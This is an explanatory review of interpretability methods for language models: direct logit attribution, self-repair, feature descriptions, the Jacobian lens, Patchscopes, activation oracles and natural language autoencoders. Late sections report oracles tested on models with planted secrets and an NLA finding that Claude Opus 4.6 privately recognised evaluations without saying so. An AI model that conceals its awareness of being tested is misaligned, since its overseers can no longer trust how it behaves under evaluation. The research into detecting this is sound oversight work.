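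Janiak and colleagues deliberately designed the "bottom" prompt as an extreme case. They looked for tokens whose unembedding rows consistently line up with the head's output, and selected "bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore common in Python code. They then wrote a prompt for each that made it the natural next word. For example, "I went to university at Michigan" leads to "State". The other three prompts gave the same result as "bottom" when unrelated text replaced the head's input. Because the tokens were chosen to fit the head, these results don't show how often a high score is misleading. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one word can cancel out, and also using activation patching to capture indirect effects.

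Erasure also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. Its late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the token the model went on to predict. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that promoted the token, those MLPs lowered its logit less, so they had been responding to that layer's output. McGrath and colleagues see this as a problem for work that decodes the outputs of individual layers, including that of Geva and colleagues. If a later layer undoes part of an output, the word list for that output overstates its effect.

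### Self-repair and the comparison with ablation

One way to check an attribution score is to remove, or ablate, the component and see whether the logit falls by the same amount. McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and compared the change in the answer's logit with the layer's direct effect. For most prompts and layers, ablation changed the logit by less than the direct effect, although it should have changed it by more because it can also disrupt everything downstream.

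This happened because later layers changed their outputs. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, removing one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, though it is more commonly called self-repair. In the layers where compensation was strongest, this effect and reduced suppression by late MLPs together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

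A toy model from the same paper shows why erasure and self-repair are easy to confuse. One component writes 2 to a logit, and a later component responds to it.

| Case | First component | Later component | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, first component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, first component removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

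In both cases the first component has a direct effect of 2, and removing it changes nothing. Under erasure the attribution is misleading, because the later component cancels the 2. Under self-repair the attribution correctly describes the intact model, and the ablation is misleading. The later component's contribution in the intact run distinguishes the two cases, because it is negative under erasure and zero under self-repair. Its contribution rises by 2 in both cases when the first component is removed, so that change doesn't distinguish them.

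Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the comparison into a measure for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in models from several families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct word.

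Part of this compensation comes from the final normalization rather than from other heads or neurons. Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor raises everything else by 2 percent. The new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 rather than 0.5. On average, this rescaling offset around 30 percent of a head's direct effect across many layers, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. They suggest holding the normalization fixed during ablations, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros, because that changes the vector's length the most.

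Another part of self-repair comes from reduced erasure. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and now lowered it less. Their measure counts this as self-repair, so it covers both cases in the toy model. The neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

A small ablation effect is therefore not enough to dismiss a high attribution score. Rushing and Nanda consider the problem manageable when looking for the main components behind a behaviour, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. The problem is more serious for components near the cut-off, which a study could wrongly include or leave out.

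### What activates a feature and what it promotes

A component's word list may describe only half of its function, even when its output reaches the unembedding intact. In the MLP formula, the key vector determines when a neuron activates and the value vector determines what it adds, and the two vectors can relate to different topics.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of describing a feature automatically. In each, a language model receives evidence about the feature and writes a short summary of it.

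- MaxAct uses the passages that activate the feature most strongly.
- VocabProj uses the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens from the feature's vector after normalization and the unembedding.
- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random snippets with the feature held at a high value, and uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most.

They then tested the descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it affects. For the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the model under study wrote text with the feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description,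 so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The table gives the percentage of SAE features whose descriptions passed, with the input test first and the output test second.

| Evidence used | Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | GPT-2 small, MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
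| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three combined | 66.6 / 64.9 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |

Descriptions based on activating passages had the best single-method score on every input test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that output-side methods do better on the output test, but the results are less uniform than that. Both output-side methods beat activating passages in Gemma-2. In Llama-3.1's residual stream, however, activating passages beat VocabProj by more than seven points, and in GPT-2's MLP layers no method did much better than guessing. The very low input scores are probably due to features that are exactly zero on most text. If none of the ten sentences activates such a feature, the two averages tie and the description fails.

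Like direct logit attribution, VocabProj skips the later layers, so it misses effects that pass through them. TokenChange runs those layers and so includes these indirect effects. This gave it a clear advantage in Llama-3.1's residual stream, but none in Gemma-2's. VocabProj did better on the output test for features in deeper layers, as one would expect if early features act mostly through later ones. Its great advantage is that it needs little computation. Using it to describe all the MLP neurons of Gemma-2 2B took an estimated 140 times less computation than searching even a small sample of text for activating passages.

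Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, the word list gave a broader version of the concept in the passages, and for another 23 percent, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13 percent, the descriptions had no clear relation. The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement among all features could well be lower.

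The blog version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the example of a feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B. The feature activates most on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and its top output tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". Seen separately, the inputs suggest a feature for events and the outputs a feature for units of time. Together they suggest that it helps the model continue an event with a time word, as in "election year" or "inauguration day".

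A feature's output tokens can also help find inputs that activate it but that a search of ordinary text misses. Researchers call a feature dead if nothing in their dataset activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the output tokens and descriptions of 1,850 dead Gemma-2 features, and activated 62 percent of those in the residual stream and 9.1 percent of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker and one token. With about 1,600 attempts per feature, some would probably have succeeded by chance, so a comparison with random tokens would help show how much the output tokens and descriptions contributed.

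Output-side descriptions may still fail for features that words don't easily express, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

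## The Jacobian lens: a readout built from average causal effects

The logit lens and direct logit attribution ignore what later layers do with a vector. The tuned lens compensates for those layers by learning to predict the model's output, so it can display words that the model has not computed yet. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead accounts for them by measuring how small changes to a vector alter the model's final states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and applied it mainly to the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that the words it displays name concepts the model is ready to express, and that the model also reasons with these concepts when it does not mention them.

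### How the lens is computed

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Take the residual stream vector h_(ℓ,t) at layer ℓ and position t, nudge its j-th coordinate by a tiny amount, and let the remaining layers run. The entry in row i and column j is the resulting change in coordinate i of the final vector, divided by the size of the nudge. Because attention carries information forward, the nudge can affect the final vector at position t and at every later position t′. The lens averages these tables and then applies the usual output layer:

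J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

JLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers can reuse on any prompt. Replacing each matrix with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

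In the three-coordinate example from the first section, the last layer turns (x, y, z) into (0, y + 2z, z), so its Jacobian has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the early state (2, 0, 1.5) by this matrix gives (0, 3, 1.5), which decodes as "dog" at 95 percent, matching the model's final output.

That layer is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every input. In a real model the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, which is why averaging matters. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a nudge towards "spider" raises the score of "8". Across a thousand unrelated texts, this effect should mostly average out, while a tendency to make the word "spider" more likely, now or later, should remain. The average is meant to separate the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses the concept in one context.

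Averaging also hides effects that change sign. If a direction raises a word's logit by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average is zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derive a similar preference for consistency. They show that the lens favours coherent directions, roughly those along which a small change grows consistently through the layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that a few pairs of positions dominate the average. In many of these pairs, the nudge and its effect are at the same position, while others involve particular positions with unusually large derivatives. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes excluding them from the average.

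The J-lens differs from a fitted map, such as the tuned lens, because it uses derivatives. Suppose two coordinates are always equal in ordinary text, and only the second affects a word's logit, with a weight of 2. A fitted map can predict the logit perfectly with weights of 1 and 1, or 2 and 0. The derivatives are 0 and 2, because each measures the effect of changing one coordinate while the other stays fixed.

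### J-space

Each token w has a lens vector, the direction in layer ℓ that raises its score. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score in full as

score(w) = (J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w) · h_ℓ / r(J_ℓ h_ℓ),

where u_w is the token's row in the unembedding, Γ holds the learned multipliers of the final normalization, and r is the number it divides by. Since r is the same for every token, the ranking depends only on the dot products between the activation and the lens vectors.

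A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted sums of lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of weighted sums that use only a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. An activation's J-space part is the nearest such sum, which an algorithm finds approximately by adding lens vectors step by step. J-space is not a subspace, because adding two of its members can produce a vector that needs 50 lens vectors.

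The limit of 25 has some empirical basis. In the middle layers of a typical run, adding lens vectors beyond 25 improved the reconstruction less than adding random directions did. With 25 vectors, the J-space part explained at most 10 percent of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, points out that variance does not measure information, so a small part of a vector can carry most of what matters for a given behaviour.

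### Changing an unspoken choice

To test whether the decoded words affect the model's answer, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" lens vectors in the activation at every position in the text, the model answered "Rugby" instead.

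If the two lens vectors form the columns of a matrix V, the swap first finds their amounts in the activation, c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. It then replaces h with

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two numbers in c. An activation with 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" would end up with 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby". Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

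Across fourteen categories, the researchers chose targets that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap moved the target into the top five outputs in 88 percent of trials.

To test whether other vectors for the same concept would work equally well, they also built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. With all edits scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space parts put the target in the top five in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainders.

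That 5 percent could still have passed through J-space if later layers rebuilt the concept there. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainders again while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run. The effect fell to zero.

These results are partly circular. A lens vector is defined as the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say a word, and the remainder is what is left after removing such directions, so it would be surprising if the remainder were better at making the model say the word. The clamp has a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues applied it at every layer, and in the last few layers a lens vector nearly coincides with the token's row in the unembedding. Holding that coordinate fixed nearly fixes the word's own logit, so we would expect an effect near zero.

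The circularity is only partial, because the average effect of tiny changes need not predict the effect of a large edit in a particular prompt. In *MicroLens* (2026), adding a word's unembedding row made that word the top prediction for at least 90 percent of items, starting at about layers 6 to 8. Adding its J-lens vector achieved this only starting at layers 22 to 30, depending on the task. So the way J-lens vectors are built does not guarantee even that adding one will make the model output its word.

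In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that a researcher might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added one lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message, which put the edit further from the answer than in the first experiment. The model reported the right concept in most trials and did not start saying "lightning" elsewhere in its reply. The vector therefore did more than push the model to say the word at the next opportunity.

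This result has been harder to obtain in open models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that run the same layers several times. In one of them, Huginn, replacing a concept the model was about to name with another put the new concept in the top five in 124 of 126 cases. But when the researchers injected a concept the model was not already computing, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also failed this test, but another looped model, Ouro, gave the injected concept as its top answer in 31 percent of cases.

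### Redirecting reasoning steps that the model never states

Swaps are less circular when the edited word is not the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". The definition of the lens does not guarantee this result, because the "ant" vector is built to promote the word "ant", not the number 6.

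On 50 two-step factual questions, such swaps made the new answer the model's top prediction in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The replacements were chosen at random from the same category as the true intermediate step.

The "spider" vector might still contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would edit the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers' lens vectors and comparing the layers at which each edit worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network. If the concept swaps had worked only through a trace of the answer, both kinds of swap should have worked at similar depths.

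They also repeated the comparison between J-space parts and remainders using vectors built independently of the lens. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Over 90 questions, swapping that part redirected the answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for the lens vectors and 28 percent for the remainder. Clamping the concept's J-space coordinates lowered the remainder's success rate to 6 percent.

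This clamp is more informative than the earlier one because it fixes the coordinates for "China", for example, but leaves the model free to answer "Beijing" or "Paris". The drop from 28 to 6 percent suggests that much of the remainder's effect passed through J-space. But 28 percent is too high for the J-space part to be the only useful representation of these concepts before the clamp.

Gurnee and colleagues used a separate method to check the lens on arithmetic. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths. To change an intermediate result, they computed the average difference between activations for two of its values and added that difference at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 redirected the answer around layer 71 (layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth), changing the 42 did so around layer 79, and changing the 49 worked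 only in the last few layers. The difference vectors did not come from the lens, so their agreement with its timing is good evidence that the decoded numbers track steps in the calculation.

In another test, one swap had to work for several questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. The success rate varied greatly with the kind of concept. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly aligned with its lens vector. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space or represent them in directions that differ from those of the number words.

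### Words that are present but unused

Some of the same experiments show that a concept the lens detects in a passage can affect the model's output on one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish texts that did not name their language, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. They then replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the question. Asked for the language, the model answered "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the text, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was the same for eight passages in different languages.

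So the decoded word was correct, but the model used the corresponding representation for only some tasks. Someone who saw only the word "Spanish" while the model continued the text could wrongly conclude that this representation determined the output language.

A word's absence from the lens does not show that the model lacks the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of regular width, it broke its lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks in the continuation task.

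The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position over a range of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero at the highest setting. Scores for sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a proposed system that makes a small amount of information available to many processes in the brain. The results suggest that some of these tasks depend on J-space more than others, but the researchers cannot yet predict which new tasks will depend on it.

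### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often each lens listed the concept among its top words at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions but large for other sets, such as poetry and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last and almost never listed the concept in two sets.

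One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards without showing the steps before it, and it skipped ahead in the same way in the toy model.

The tuned lens includes a constant term, which accounted for almost all the difference between its readouts and the logit lens's in roughly the first third of the layers. The improvement in its predictions there therefore had little to do with the activation being read.

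The intervention results were consistent with the readout results. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for an intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors for that concept. Swaps with J-lens vectors also changed the answer more often in all three Claude models.

The ranking reversed when the task was to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. This may be partly because the J-lens omits a constant. Near a typical activation h̄, a linear approximation of the later layers is f(h) ≈ f(h̄) + J(h − h̄), but the lens keeps only Jh. The missing constant, f(h̄) − Jh̄, would supply much of the general tendency towards common words. Omitting it helps the lens find an unspoken "Mars", but makes next-token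 accuracy a poor test of the lens.

### Limits of a one-word vocabulary

The lens can name only concepts that have their own token, so it rendered "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also leaves out how the concepts are related. Some lists at other positions made no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they failed to recognise.

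The researchers tried to extend the method with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged activations from passages that led up to the word without using it, then computed the vector that best separated these activations from those for passages leading up to other words. Using these vectors to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Using the vectors for the names' first tokens did not. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

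A swap can fail even when the word is a single token. *MicroLens* tested swaps on antonym prompts with Gemma-3-4B-it, where changing the input word should change its opposite. The swap worked for one of 100 pairs. At the word "comfortable" in the prompt, the J-lens gave formatting tokens instead of the word itself. On two fact-lookup tasks, J-lens swaps worked for 73 and 45 percent of pairs, compared with 2 and 16 percent for logit lens swaps. The paper recommends first checking whether the J-lens shows a word at its own position, since a swap is unlikely to work otherwise.

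In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Either the model has not yet formed concepts that it could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian is a poor approximation over so many layers. In an experiment that did not rely on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names and measured how close each activation was to that of either country. In early layers, the activation changed in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, where the lens begins to give sensible words, it usually settled on one country. Something in the model does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still hold concepts the model could express.

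The text used for averaging can also affect the language of the decoded words, as in the earlier comparison of English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to give the Chinese antonym of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and swapping their vectors for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model therefore used something aligned with those English vectors. As with the experiments on Llama-2, that could be a concept shared across languages that the lens happened to render in English.

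### Replications and disputes

Anthropic released its code, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, provides ready-made lenses for 36 models, so researchers can repeat the work on open models. In a small demonstration with Gemma-3-4B, *J-Space* used the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

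Anthropic also invited an outside review, which included a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with an average over just 25 prompts. The replication reproduced several of the main experiments, but the separation between intermediate concepts and answers was less clear. For some two-step questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may share a general component for things French, and editing that component could change the answer without any intermediate step. In Claude, the difference in depth is evidence against this explanation, but it does not rule it out for every model or question.

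A new finding from the Qwen replication was that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared at the ends of ambiguous lines, such as a phrase that could come from either a story or a song. Subtracting their lens vectors made the model worse at working out the context. This evidence is preliminary, since steering can also damage a model in other ways.

The review judged the J-lens more useful for generating hypotheses than for validating them. A reader can ignore a few irrelevant words in a list, but an intervention with an imprecise vector changes unrelated things and may leave part of the concept in place. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reached a similar view after testing Minerva-7B on only 25 prompts. In three of them, removing a false claim's direction made the response worse. The same caution applies to using the lens to audit models for hidden aims. The two-step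 swaps in Claude are a partial exception because the researchers predicted a specific new answer and tested it against other vectors.

The J-lens reportedly failed in an independent experiment on GPT-2, which measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final next-token prediction. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the small model's lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

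This test does not contradict the main claim of Gurnee and colleagues, who themselves found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

A second measure, the log-probability of the next five tokens of the text, came closer to the purpose of the lens. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens scored these tokens 8 to 9 units lower than the logit lens did, making their probabilities thousands of times smaller. The measure is still imperfect, because the lens is meant to show concepts the model is ready to mention at some point, not the exact words that follow, many of which are common words such as "the". But the size of the gap suggests that the fitted lens was poor. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence, where GPT-2's activations can be extremely large, improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still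 far behind the logit lens.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against using the J-lens to predict GPT-2's output. It did not test whether the lens finds unspoken intermediate concepts in GPT-2 or whether swapping them changes the answer. Testing that would require two-step questions that such a small model can answer reliably.

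## Describing activations in sentences with a second model

A language model can describe an activation in sentences, which can state relations between concepts that a word list leaves out. Researchers insert the activation into the model's input in place of a word, and the model writes a description. The model that writes the description is called the verbalizer, and the model that produced the activation is the target. The verbalizer also draws on its own knowledge of the world and writes fluently no matter what it receives, so some of a description may be confabulation, content that comes from the verbalizer and not from the activation. Image generators that fill in missing detail have the same problem.

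### Patchscopes

The simplest verbalizer is an untrained copy of the target. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general procedure:

1. Run the target on a text and save the activation h at one layer and position.
2. If the verbalizer uses different coordinates, convert h with a function f.
3. Run the verbalizer on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X", up to a chosen layer.
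4. Replace the placeholder's activation with f(h), let the remaining layers run, and let the verbalizer continue the text.

The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which the researcher inserts the vector at the last layer, so only the unembedding remains. Inserting it earlier gives the verbalizer more layers to interpret it. One Patchscopes prompt repeats arbitrary tokens in pairs, which encourages the verbalizer to repeat the inserted token too. From layer 10 upwards, in four models, this prompt recovered the target's next-token prediction better than the logit lens or a fitted linear map. With prompts designed to extract a particular attribute, Patchscopes beat trained probes on six of twelve tasks and did about as well on five others.

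The extra layers can also add content. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the information can be decoded from the inserted vector with the help of the later computation. If a researcher inserts the vector for "France" into "The capital of X is" and the verbalizer continues with "Paris", the vector may contain nothing about Paris. The verbalizer's own weights can supply the capital once the vector identifies the country. The original text can affect the description only through the inserted vector, because the verbalizer does not receive that text as input.

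The same doubt applies to one of the paper's examples. As the model processed the last word of "Alexander the Great", successive layers decoded to "Great Britain", then "the Great Depression", and finally Alexander the Great. The model may pass through these candidates as it resolves the name, or the early layers may hold little more than the word "Great", which the verbalizer completes with a familiar phrase.

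### Activation oracles

An untrained verbalizer has never processed another layer's activation in place of a word. Researchers can train it to do so if they have questions about activations with known answers. The earlier LatentQA project trained models on one such set of questions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained them on a much wider range, so that they would answer any question a researcher might ask.

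The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The added vector always has the same length as h, whatever the length of v. This lets one oracle accept whole activations, differences between activations and SAE features. But, as with rescaled CLIP vectors, a negligible leftover then enters as strongly as a full activation.

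The training set held about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to give the 1 to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The correct answers came from the target's input text, since nobody has an independent record of what an activation contains. This training rewards an oracle for inferring that text and answering from it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles mainly on models with planted secrets or habits, where the oracles matched or beat other activation-based methods on all four tasks.

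### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic removed the question in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. An activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h and writes a description z. An activation reconstructor (AR) receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Training minimizes the average squared error,

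L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the text that the AV writes for h.

The paper reports reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

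Both models start as copies of the target, but an untrained AV writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet ends. The AV learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the AR learned to produce the activations from the guesses. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the AV more the better the AR could rebuild the activation from its text, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting style. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

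An NLA can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. An oracle, by contrast, gets hints from the question it is asked. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10 percent. When asked about the assistant's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated, made-up story about memorable brand names.

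The researchers also used NLAs to intervene on the model. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the AR, and steered the model with the difference between the results. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although steering succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

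This is evidence that the AR maps words to directions that the target model uses. It is weaker evidence that the AV's description is accurate, because the AR might produce a working mouse-minus-rabbit vector from text that the AV never wrote. Steering with edited descriptions of other activations, or with sentences written by a person, would help distinguish the AR's contribution from the AV's.

### How often NLAs confabulate

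Many claims in an NLA's descriptions are about the text the target read, so a reader can check them against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into claims and compare each with the text. The text supported 64 percent of claims about its theme, 28 percent of claims that named a person or other entity, and 24 percent of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

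The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and treating individual details with suspicion.

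None of this tests whether NLAs can show what the model is thinking, rather than what it has read, which is what makes them attractive. The paper's main example is whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the suspicion never appeared in the model's output. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more natural lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

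These results could mean either that the target model privately recognises tests or that the AV does the recognising. The AV starts as a copy of the target, so it has seen the same benchmarks and may be able to name one from an activation that holds the gist of a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that an AV could infer more than the activation contains, but they suspect it has less scope to do so than a model that sees the whole text, since it receives only one activation.

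Steering provides a partial check. When the researchers added a "this is a test" direction to the target's activations, the descriptions mentioned tests more often, and when they subtracted it, less often. But they added the direction at every layer, including the one the AV reads. The AV can evidently detect the direction when it is added, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it is present in an ordinary run.

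### Does the verbalizer need the activation?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) give a testable definition of privileged information as information that a researcher can get from the target model's internal states but not by prompting it. If a verbalizer conveys only information from the input text or from its own training, the researcher learns no more about the target than by reading the text.

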